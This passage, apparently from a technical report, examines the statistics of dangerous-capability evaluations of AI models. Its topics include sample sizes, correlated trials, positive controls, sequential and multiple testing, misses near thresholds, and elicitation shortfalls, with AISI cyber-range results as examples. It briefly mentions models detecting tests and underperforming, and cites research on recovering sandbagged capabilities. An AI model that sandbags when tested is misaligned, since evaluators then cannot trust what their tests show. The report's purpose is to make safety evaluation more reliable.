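|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 459 | about 170 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 4,603 | about 1,700 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 46,050 | about 17,000 |

The 43-to-1 odds come from the running example. They reduce the testing needed by more than four fifths, which is reasonable only if the prior is right. Under any of these assumptions, a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials to rule out.

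Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the feasible maximum. A clean result from that many trials can't halve the odds of danger if the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular biological or chemical danger is in this range, since the true rates are largely unmeasured.

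Existing benchmarks seem better at detecting common harms than rare ones. Kaur examined eight test suites with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. A model with a 1% harm rate would complete AdvBench without a harmful output only 0.5% of the time, so a clean run is strong evidence against a rate that high. But a model with a 0.1% harm rate would have a clean run 59% of the time.

Kaur shows that a single harmful output in 520 prompts can be evidence that a model is acceptable. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, this result favors the acceptable rate by a factor of nearly seven, because an unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs on average and an acceptable one between two and three. This applies only when comparing two nonzero rates. If the question is whether a model can design a working weapon at all, one genuine success shows that it can, however many times it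 fails.

The comparison also depends on choosing two exact rates, but a model's real rate could be between them or just above the higher one. A clean run on one set of prompts is also weak evidence about different prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts covered a narrow range and differed from ordinary use. Attackers' requests may be more like the benchmark prompts, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

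### Repeated attempts at the same task

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent. Tests often break this assumption by using near-copies of a few prompts, the problem Llewellyn and colleagues studied, or by running the same task many times.

Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

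This correction was designed for variances, and Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for an upper bound. A better method, the beta-binomial model, lets the success rate vary from group to group. Suppose evaluators run six tasks ten times each, and the AI model's average success rate is 5%.

| Correlation within each task | Chance of no success in 60 attempts |
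|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1 | 74% |

If the attempts were independent, seeing no successes would be barely enough to rule out a 5% success rate. If attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.5, it would be weak evidence, because a model may be hopeless at the six chosen tasks and good at others. At a correlation of 1, repeating a task adds nothing, so the evaluators have in effect made only six attempts. They would have learned much more by spending the same budget on 60 different tasks.

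Kaur gives an example of a published result that is hard to interpret. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as one trial gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and on one of the four prompts about half the responses were bad. Users receive individual responses, and readers can't work out from the published count what share of the 1,640 were bad.

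### Checking that the test can detect the capability

A model may also fail because the testers did a poor job. To address this, Kaur proposes a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Evaluators run the same procedure on it and record how often they bring out the capability.

They also need to know how often the procedure wrongly reports a success with a safe model. Suppose a team of experts elicits the capability from the positive control in 90% of its campaigns and reports it for safe models in 10%. One clean campaign divides the odds of danger by nine, because a clean result has a 10% chance with a dangerous model and a 90% chance with a safe one. Three clean campaigns divide the odds by 729. With even prior odds and a loss ratio of 100, that would be enough to clear the model, whereas a passive benchmark would need thousands of prompts.

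If the team reports a success for safe models 85% of the time, five clean campaigns reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of only 7.6. If the team never raises a false alarm but finds the capability in the positive control only 20% of the time, reducing the odds by a factor of 100 takes 21 clean campaigns. Readers therefore need to know how often the team reports a success for safe models as well as for dangerous ones.

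Each campaign counts as a single trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. Counting the messages separately would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. The numbers in these examples are hypothetical. Kaur admits that the false-alarm rate is especially hard to measure because doing so requires models known to be safe. The positive control can also mislead if the new model detects that it is being tested and underperforms as a result, while the control does not.

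### Stopping before the test is finished

Evaluators often look at results as they arrive, and may be tempted to keep testing until the result is reassuring. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a researcher who keeps collecting data and checking an ordinary p-value will eventually reject the null hypothesis even if it is true.

Extending a test even a few times can more than double the chance of wrongly clearing a model. Suppose evaluators using the first table in this section plan 59 attempts, but when the model succeeds once, they extend the test to 93, then to 124, and so on up to 181. They clear the model if it passes at any stage. Each stage has at most a 5% chance of clearing a model with a 5% success rate, but the chance of clearing it at some stage is about 12%.

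The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method that permits a look after every attempt, originally for quality control in manufacturing. His sequential probability ratio test compares two rates, say a dangerous rate of 5% and a safe rate of 1%. After s successes and f failures, the likelihood ratio is:

R = (0.05 / 0.01)ˢ × (0.95 / 0.99)ᶠ

Each success multiplies R by five, and each failure reduces it by about 4%. The evaluators keep testing until R crosses one of two boundaries. If a is the acceptable chance of a miss and b the acceptable chance of a false alarm, they:

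- clear the model when R ≤ a / (1 − b)
- flag the model when R ≥ (1 − a) / b

The lower boundary follows from the definition of R. Any series of results that ends there is at most a / (1 − b) times as likely for the dangerous model as for the safe one. The safe model reaches that boundary with a probability of about 1 − b, so the dangerous model reaches it with a probability of about a or less. The upper boundary follows in the same way. Both boundaries are slightly approximate because R moves in jumps and can pass a boundary without landing on it.

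If both error rates are 5%, the boundaries are 1/19 and 19. The evaluators clear a model after 72 straight failures, and each success adds about 40 attempts to that requirement. They flag it if it succeeds twice in the first eight attempts or three times in the first 48. Testing a model with a 1% success rate takes about 110 attempts on average, compared with 181 for a fixed test with similar error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi likewise report that sequential testing needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

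The saving is only an average. Testing tends to take longer when the model's success rate is between 1% and 5%, and some tests would run well past 181 attempts. Evaluators who set a maximum number of attempts need to decide in advance what to do if a test reaches it. Continuing to restrict the model fits the presumption that it is dangerous.

Later statisticians developed methods that require no plan for when to stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reforms, explains these methods as a bet against the null hypothesis. An evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the model is safe. With the same two rates, each failure multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success divides it by five. If the model's true rate is 5%, the bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore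 clear the model once the money reaches $20, however often they have checked. With no successes, that takes 73 attempts, only 14 more than the fixed test.

### Testing for many capabilities

Testing several capabilities creates more chances for error. If a model is right at the limit in ten independent areas and each test has a 5% chance of clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two corrections that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive for this setting, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Dividing 5% among ten tests leaves 0.5% for each, so ruling out a 5% success rate takes 104 straight failures in each area instead of 59.

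Evaluators do not need this correction if they release a model only when it passes every test. A model with one dangerous capability must still pass the test for that capability, so its chance of release is at most 5% even without the correction. The correction matters if a developer acts on each result separately, such as by removing the cybersecurity safeguards as soon as the model passes the cybersecurity test.

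The other correction comes from a test by the statistician R. J. Simes. Evaluators rank the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the second smallest with twice that, and so on, where m is the number of tests. They reject the joint null hypothesis if any p-value is at or below its threshold. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) includes a proof that the error rate is exactly 5% when the tests are independent, every null hypothesis is true and the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

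Bonferroni's method has a joint version too, which *Multiple testing* (2026) calls a global test. It rejects the joint hypothesis if any p-value is at most 0.05/m. If the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous in all ten areas, rejecting it shows only that the model is below the limit in at least one of them, and it could still be dangerous in the other nine.

### Three successes in ten attempts

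Small samples are common even in well-funded evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a later saved version of the same model.

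The earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for its success rate. The newer one succeeded in 6 of 10, which gives an interval of 26% to 88%. These results alone don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better. If both had the same success rate and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes 18% of the time. AISI also had evidence of improvement from a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one had not completed.

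The wide intervals matter less for a decision about danger than they might seem to. Three successes in ten are enough to reject any rate below 7%, so an evaluator with a limit of 5% would have to flag the model. If the threshold is being able to complete the attack at all, one success is enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states the general rule that evaluations establish lower bounds on what a system can do.

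These intervals describe only how results vary when a model repeats the same attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) classifies The Last Ones as a single long task, so ten runs of it count as one group when calculating the design effect. Success rates on other networks could be well outside the interval. For example, the earlier checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower, although it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones the test was meant to cover.

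The rate also depends on the conditions AISI chose. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and AISI expected more successes with a higher limit. Success was easier, however, because the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which puts its success rate on that network above 74% with 95% confidence. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve attempts each would be enough to show that the newer model is better at this task, but 12 failures would still leave an upper bound of 22% on the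 older model's success rate. That is too high to consider that model safe if succeeding on one attempt in ten would be dangerous.

### A trial with only nine successes

The laboratory trial that CSIS cited as finding no significant effect of AI is harder to interpret than that summary suggests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, participants used harmless materials and worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

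The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that AI gave no help against the one-sided alternative that it did. The p-value was 0.759, so they couldn't reject the null hypothesis. This result doesn't rule out that AI gave dangerous help. To rule that out, evaluators need to start from the null hypothesis that AI increases success by at least some dangerous amount, and reject it.

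The published counts allow such a test. Nine people in total completed the sequence. If AI had doubled the odds of success, four or fewer of those nine would be in the AI group about 15% of the time, so the trial doesn't rule out doubling at the usual 5% level. If AI had tripled the odds, the probability would be 5.1%, just above that level. The observed split is only about 2.4 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it doubled the odds, so someone who began by thinking those two possibilities equally likely should still give doubling a probability of about 30%.

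The trial was inconclusive because far fewer people succeeded than its designers expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, which would have given the test 90% power. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the test had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, so it would probably have found no significant difference even if AI had that effect.

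Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). At 21 of the 22 stages that made up the tasks, more people in the AI group than in the internet group had reached that stage. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks, including two outside the main sequence, in a hierarchical model. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.

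This analysis used partial pooling, which moved the estimated ratio for the main outcome from a raw 0.79 to 1.32 because participants with AI had done better on most of the individual tasks. Shrinkage made AI look more helpful here, whereas it made a dangerous model look safer in the running example. The pooled estimate makes better use of the data than a ratio based on nine completions, but Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related.

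In a trial like this, where the null hypothesis is that AI doesn't help, correcting for multiple testing can also work against safety, because it reduces false alarms but increases misses. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the AI group's advantage in the cell task had a p-value of 0.025. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four individual tasks, since they considered each a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, making this another nonsignificant result.

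The trial provides some reassurance. Hong and colleagues conclude that it probably rules out more than a 2.6-fold increase in novices' success on a typical task when they use mid-2025 models. They caution against treating that as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Ruling out a doubling would require a considerably larger trial. If AI made no difference and about 6% of people completed the sequence, a rough calculation suggests that about 400 people in each group would give an 80% chance of ruling it out.

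## Why models just past the threshold are the most often missed

More testing helps least with models that are only just dangerous. In the running example, the threshold is 60 and the short test's noise has a standard deviation of 5, so a model with a true capability of 65 scores below 60 about 16% of the time. Quadrupling the number of tasks cuts that to 2%. For a model at 61, it cuts the miss rate only from 42% to 34%.

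### Miss rates under three rules

Evaluators could flag a model when its raw score is at least 60, when its posterior mean is at least 60, or when its chance of being dangerous is at least 5%. The third option is the cost-weighted rule at a loss ratio of 19. The table shows how often evaluators using each rule would miss a dangerous model on the short test.

| True capability | Raw score against 60 | Posterior mean against 60 | Cost-weighted rule |
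|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 42% | 96% | 30% |
| 62 | 34% | 95% | 23% |
| 65 | 16% | 84% | 9% |
| 70 | 2% | 50% | 1% |

Only noise affects the raw-score column. Scores average out to the true capability, so evaluators miss the model at 61 whenever its score is more than 1 point too low, which is common, but they miss the model at 70 only when its score is more than 10 points too low.

The posterior-mean column adds shrinkage, so a score has to reach 70 before the estimate reaches 60. Evaluators will flag the model at 61 only if the test overstates its level by at least 9 points. If the test's error is zero, they clear every dangerous model below 70.

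Under the cost-weighted rule, evaluators flag a model once its score reaches 58.4, or its estimate reaches 54.2, so they miss fewer models than they would by comparing raw scores with 60.

With a noiseless test, evaluators would never miss the model at 62. Noise alone makes them miss it 34% of the time. Shrinking the estimate but keeping the cut-off at 60 raises the miss rate to 95%, and lowering the cut-off to 54.2 reduces it to 23%. So most of the misses in the posterior-mean column come from shrinking the estimate without moving the cut-off, and evaluators can avoid them without more testing.

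The cost-weighted rule also produces more false alarms. A model at 59 is below the threshold, but evaluators flag it 55% of the time under this rule, compared with 42% when they use its raw score and 1% when they use its posterior mean.

Models just past the threshold are also the most common dangerous models. Of the 228 dangerous models in a population of 10,000, about 146 are between 60 and 62, and only 14 are above 65. Evaluators who compare raw scores with 60 miss about 83 models, 63 of them between 60 and 62. That range also accounts for about two thirds of the misses under the posterior-mean rule and almost four fifths under the cost-weighted rule.

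Epidemiologists have seen shrinkage hide moderately raised risks in much the same way. Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004), in *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*, simulated disease counts in 532 small districts of Yorkshire, England, and gave a few of them a raised risk. Their main model pulled each district's estimate toward those of its neighbors. In a small cluster of high-risk districts with about 20 expected cases each, the average estimate was only 1.05 times normal when the true risk was 1.5 times normal, and 1.23 when the true risk was double.

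Using the whole posterior revealed many more of these districts. Flagging every district with at least an 80% probability of above-normal risk caught about half of those with 1.5 times the normal risk and at least three quarters of those with double the risk. This rule wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of ordinary districts. It caught districts with triple the risk almost every time, even with only five expected cases per district.

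Changing the prior helped less. A version with heavier tails performed about the same. One that sorted districts into risk groups estimated tripled risks well but didn't detect any isolated districts with 1.5 times the normal risk. Richardson and colleagues considered this conservatism a strength because they wanted to avoid false alarms about disease, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually care more about avoiding misses.

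### The trade-off at the threshold

No choice of cut-off can make both kinds of error rare close to the threshold. A model at 60.01 and a model at 59.99 are almost identical, so a test with continuous scores is almost equally likely to flag either of them. Flagging the first is a hit and flagging the second is a false alarm. Since the miss rate is one minus the hit rate:

miss rate just above the threshold + false-alarm rate just below it ≈ 1

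At the threshold, the miss and false-alarm rates add up to 100% under all three rules, but the split differs. It is 50% and 50% with raw scores, 98% and 2% with posterior means, and 37% and 63% with the cost-weighted rule. The miss rate at 61 and the false-alarm rate at 59 still add up to between 84% and 98%, depending on the rule.

Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, explain the same problem in choosing the best of several options, such as crop varieties or drugs, from noisy samples. If the chance of rejecting a hypothesis changes smoothly with the true values, the two error rates must add up to one at the boundary. No procedure can then keep both below 5% for every set of true values. The usual workaround is an indifference zone, which Bechhofer proposed for these problems in 1954. The analyst picks the smallest difference worth detecting and guarantees low error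 rates only for larger differences.

A developer's promise of 95% reliability for models at least two points from the threshold doesn't cover a model at 61, which is inside the zone. Similarly, researchers have found procedures that reliably pick the best option when it is clearly ahead but don't reliably pick a good one when several are close.

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits* (2010) traces the idea of an indifference zone to Wald and gives the cost of testing as one of his reasons for it. Getting both error rates down to 5% takes about 17 times as many tasks as the short test for models at 58 and 62, about 68 times as many for models at 59 and 61, and about 270 times as many for models at 59.5 and 60.5.

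Evaluators can still choose which side of the threshold the errors fall on. The earlier sequential test compared a safe success rate of 1% with a dangerous rate of 5%, so its indifference zone was entirely on the safe side. A model with a success rate of exactly 5% had only about a 5% chance of being cleared, and a model at 4.9% had nearly the same chance even though it was below the limit.

### When testing thins out above the threshold

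In the running example so far, tests measure every level of capability equally well. In practice, evaluators may have many tests for moderate dangers and few for severe ones. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of this problem in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*.

They put dangers in order of severity on a single scale and estimate how dangerous an AI model is from the most severe danger that any test detects:

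ŷ = the highest level y at which a test detects the danger

A function r(y), the test sensitivity, describes how well the tests cover each level. If an AI model's true level is above u, the chance of detecting danger in a small interval of width du around u is about r(u) du. Evaluators miss the crossing of a threshold y* only if they detect nothing anywhere between y* and the model's true level, yₜ. Multiplying the chances of detecting nothing in each small interval gives:

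P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to yₜ

Tests below the threshold don't enter the formula, because passing them shows only that the AI model is capable of lesser dangers. If the model is just past the threshold, the interval from the threshold y* to the model's level yₜ is very short, so the integral is close to zero and the chance of a miss is close to one, however good the tests are at every other level.

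Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and capability rising by one point per time step. Their first simulation holds sensitivity constant across capability levels and compares strong tests with weak ones that have a quarter of the sensitivity. The results fit sensitivities of about 2 and 0.5 per point. By the time capability reaches 10, evaluators with strong tests are almost certain to have noticed the crossing, while those with weak tests have just under a 0.1 chance of having missed it. When evaluators do notice, the average delay is 0.5 time steps with strong tests and 1.5 with weak ones.

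In the second simulation, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had the resources to build harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 0.1 with the strong tests and 0.4 with the weak ones. The average delay with the weak tests falls to 1.27 time steps, but only because the average covers just the crossings that evaluators notice, and they now have little chance of noticing one late.

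These figures describe the chance of still having missed the crossing when capability reaches 10, five points past the threshold. The formula also gives the chance of a miss closer to it:

| Points above the threshold | Strong tests | Weak tests | Strong tests, thinning out | Weak tests, thinning out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 95% | 82% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 78% | 37% | 78% |
| 1 | 14% | 61% | 14% | 61% |
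| 2 | 2% | 37% | 12% | 55% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 8% | 9% | 41% |

Improvement doesn't slow within the first point above the threshold. After that, it nearly stops, so evaluators who miss the crossing early will probably not notice it for a long time.

When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold itself into the poorly tested range, the chance of missing the crossing rose sharply, to above 0.8 in both scenarios. The strong tests no longer helped, because they covered only dangers below the threshold.

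Concentrating tests on the most severe dangers can delay detection. When the researchers made sensitivity low up to level 6 and high above it, the average delay grew by about one time step. Evaluators would have about a 90% chance of missing a model one point past the threshold. They would also have little warning that models were approaching the threshold, since they would have barely tested for lesser dangers.

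Bova and colleagues expect competition to reduce testing of this kind. In another simulation, companies invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for releasing models grow. The danger estimates are accurate for a while but fall far behind the actual danger just past the threshold, which could easily mislead people who had learned to trust them. Even when tests detect the danger, developers facing a deadline may dismiss the first warnings as false alarms.

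The sensitivities in these simulations are illustrative. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer real sensitivities from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another organization that tests AI systems.

Their model also assumes no false positives, so a test never rates an AI system as more dangerous than it is. With no false alarms just below the threshold, misses must be almost certain just above it, which is why the chance of a miss approaches 100% there instead of the 50% for raw scores in the running example. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that false positives are plausible in real tests. Allowing for them would reduce misses near the threshold but introduce false alarms.

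The formula also assumes that the test results are independent, so it overstates the chance of catching models well above the threshold. If weak elicitation affects every test, even a very dangerous model could fail them all.

### When harm grows with the excess

Evaluators might reply that missing a model at 61 does little harm because it is barely more dangerous than one at 59. This was Wald's other reason for an indifference zone. He thought it hardly matters which of two hypotheses an analyst accepts near the boundary between them.

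This argument can be checked by multiplying the chance of each error by the harm it would do. Statisticians call the result regret. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) recommends it for choosing medical treatments, partly because ordinary hypothesis tests ignore how much patients lose when a decision is wrong. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, sets out the formula for decisions that depend on a cut-off, following work by Tetenov. If the harm from a missed model is proportional to its excess over the threshold, then:

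expected loss = (true capability − 60) × P(miss)

The next table applies this to the running example. One unit is the harm from clearing a model that is one point above the threshold.

| True capability | Raw score against 60 | Posterior mean against 60 | Cost-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 62 | 0.69 | 1.9 | 0.47 |
| 65 | 0.79 | 4.2 | 0.46 |
| 70 | 0.23 | 5.0 | 0.10 |
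| Highest loss | 0.85, at 63.8 | 5.3, at 68.3 | 0.53, at 63.3 |

The objection is fairly sound for raw scores. The expected loss is close to zero at the threshold and peaks about 4 points above it. Beyond that, models exceed the threshold by more, but evaluators miss so few of them that the expected loss falls.

The fact that models just past the threshold are missed most often is a poor defense of comparing the posterior mean with 60. Under that rule, the expected loss peaks more than 8 points above the threshold, where evaluators still miss 63% of models, and the peak is about six times as high. Shrinking the estimates without changing the cut-off makes evaluators miss large excesses as well as slight ones.

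If the prior is right, only about 2 in 10,000 models are that far above the threshold, at 68 or higher. So models within 5 points of the threshold cause 83% of the total expected harm from misses under the posterior-mean rule, even though each does less harm than a more capable model would. The total expected harm under this rule is about 3.3 times as high as with raw scores. But if a new generation of models centers on 58 and evaluators keep using the old prior, about 228 in 10,000 are at 68 or higher, and evaluators miss most of those near 68.

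The minimax rule, which limits the worst expected loss, justifies a less cautious cut-off when harm is graded. In Tetenov's version, as Opocher describes it, the loss from either error grows with the distance from the threshold. If each point of missed danger counts 19 times as much as each point of unnecessary restriction, the cut-off on the short test is a score of about 54.6. It was 51.8 when every miss counted 19 times as much as every false alarm, regardless of distance.

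### When harm comes all at once

Some harms don't grow in proportion to capability. An attack on a company's network may do little damage if it stops halfway and a great deal if it succeeds. In AISI's tests on a 32-step simulated attack, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, only six more than the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, but it was the first model to finish the attack, and it did so several times.

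When an attack takes many steps, harm can rise steeply even if capability improves smoothly. If each step in a 32-step attack independently has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Raising the chance for each step to 96% raises the attack's success rate to 27%. Real attacks are less regular because models tend to get stuck at particular steps, but a small improvement on the hardest step could have a similar effect.

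If harm jumps from nothing to its full amount at the threshold of 60, the expected loss from clearing a model is proportional to the miss rate. The loss is therefore highest just past the threshold, and Wald's argument fails. If the jump comes at 65, missing a model at 61 does no harm. If it comes at 55, clearing a model between 55 and 60 is harmful even though the clearance is correct. Bova and colleagues warn that a threshold may be too high in this way, particularly if several dangerous capabilities do more harm together than separately.

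Nobody knows exactly where such a jump would be, so expected harm rises smoothly with capability, but it is already substantial at the threshold. If the jump is equally likely to be anywhere between 55 and 65, a model at 60 has a 50% chance of being past it, and a model at 61 has a 60% chance. When evaluators use raw scores, the expected loss for models between 60 and 62 is about a quarter of the full harm. It is lower for more capable models because evaluators catch them more often.

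So the objection holds only if harm both rises gradually and is close to zero at the threshold. The second condition is hard to reconcile with defining the threshold as the level where a model becomes dangerous.

### Models that improve after evaluators clear them

A model that tests slightly above the threshold may not stay there. After testing the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, AISI noted that updates to an existing model can change estimates of frontier capability even without a new release.

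Users can also get more out of an unchanged model by giving it more tokens for each task. No model AISI tested completed the 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, as AISI points out, so a failure may mean only that the model ran out of tokens. Evaluators with a budget of 10 million tokens could have recorded no successes and cleared a model that an attacker with a larger budget could use.

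Misses near the threshold are more harmful if models improve after testing. Suppose every cleared model gains 3 points after its test, and harm is proportional to how far it ends up above the threshold. With raw scores, the highest expected loss then rises from 0.85 to about 1.7 units, and it occurs for models that were 1.8 points above the threshold when tested, instead of 3.8. A model at 58 that evaluators correctly cleared would also end up above the threshold, at 61.

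### Several models in succession

When capabilities rise in small steps, the first dangerous model will be close to the threshold. If each new model is 3 points more capable than the last, the first one past a threshold of 60 will be at 63 or below. Evaluators most want to catch this first model, but their tests are least reliable near the threshold.

Evaluators who miss one model past the threshold may catch the next. Suppose three successive models have true capabilities of 61, 64 and 67, the threshold is 60, and evaluators give each model the short test. If they compare raw scores with the threshold, the chance that they miss all three is less than 1%. If they compare posterior means with the threshold and keep the same prior, that chance is about 62%.

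Noticing that at least one model has crossed the threshold is easier than catching every model that has. If five developers each have a model at 61, evaluators will probably flag at least one of them. But they also have a 93% chance of clearing at least one if they use raw scores, and an 83% chance if they use the cost-weighted rule. One cleared model may be enough for an attacker who can choose among all five.

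These calculations assume that each test has fresh, independent errors. In Bova and colleagues' model, results on unchanged tests carry over from one AI model to the next, so testing a new AI model adds information only at capability levels its predecessor could not reach. If five AI models in a row were each 0.1 points more capable than the last, the weak tests would have a 78% chance of missing all five, the same as for a single AI model half a point past the threshold.

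Errors can also build up when forecasts of danger rely on previous underestimates, as Bova and colleagues warn. Suppose evaluators center each new prior on their estimate for the previous model, give the prior and the score equal weight, and make no allowance for progress. If every model is 3 points more capable than the last, their estimates will settle at an average of 3 points too low, and they will typically recognize one model too late that the threshold has been crossed.

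## Safety margins, understated capability and tests aimed at the threshold

The test can also make estimates too low. Its errors have averaged zero in the running example so far, but weak elicitation would tend to push every score below the model's true capability, and more testing would not correct this.

### Noise and understatement

Suppose the test understates every model by 3 points, so the model with a true capability of 62 scores 59 on average. The table shows how often evaluators miss it when they compare its raw score with the threshold of 60.

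| Number of tasks | Noise standard deviation | Miss rate, no understatement | Miss rate, understated by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test | 5 | 34% | 58% |
| 4 times as many | 2.5 | 21% | 66% |
| 16 times as many | 1.25 | 5% | 79% |
| 100 times as many | 0.5 | under 0.01% | 98% |

In the last column, extra testing makes a miss more likely because the score settles on 59, which is below the threshold. It also makes the evaluators more confident in their mistake. With 100 times as many tasks, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 59 runs from 58.0 to just under 60, so it excludes both the threshold and the model's true capability.

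### Measuring the elicitation shortfall

The elicitation shortfall is the gap between what a test brings out and what the model can do. Evaluators can measure part of this gap by running the same model on the same tasks with weak, then strong elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a case from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one type in a cybersecurity benchmark. The Naptime project then gave it better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and feeds the results back to it. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

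Recent measurements mostly concern how many tokens a model may use. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that, in AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of cybersecurity tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. Success rates on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from one million to ten million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, also concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

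The shortfall also seems to be growing. AISI found both higher capability and faster progress when it tested with larger budgets, so a test with a small, fixed budget understates capability by more with each generation. An allowance based on last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

Noise makes this kind of gap hard to measure on one model. Suppose a model scores 55 on the short test with weak elicitation and 58 with strong elicitation. If the two runs used different tasks, the difference of 3 would have a standard error of about 7 and could easily be luck. Using the same tasks in both runs removes the noise from task choice. If task choice accounts for four fifths of the variance, the standard error falls to about 3.2. Averaging the gap over ten models would reduce the standard error to about 1.

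Even a precise comparison gives only a minimum, because the strong elicitation may also fall short of the model's full capability. A success rate that is still rising at the largest token budget is one warning sign, and The Decoder reports that the newest models kept improving above 100 million tokens. METR's guidelines (2024) recommend that evaluators use the best-performing version of the model and its scaffolding, and check that the model follows instructions, uses its tools properly and does no worse at such basics than its predecessors.

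The other approach is to test a reference model known to have the capability, like Kaur's positive control. Suppose its known level is 62 but it scores only 56 with ordinary prompting. If the evaluators' best methods raise its score to 61, they have recovered five sixths of the gap and still understate the model by 1 point. Models can also underperform deliberately. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports recovering 94% to 101% of the gap in eleven models trained to do so. But a reference model can only show how well the methods work on a capability that somebody has already brought out, and a new model may need methods that nobody has tried.

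How large a shortfall matters depends on who might misuse the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that for misuse, evaluators only have to find the capabilities that attackers could find. Evaluators may have advantages over attackers, such as permission to train the model further or access to a version without safety training, but those advantages disappear if someone steals the model. The paper also says that no principled method exists for telling whether evaluators have reached a model's full capability, so any allowance for the shortfall is partly a judgment.

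### Estimating success rates too low to observe

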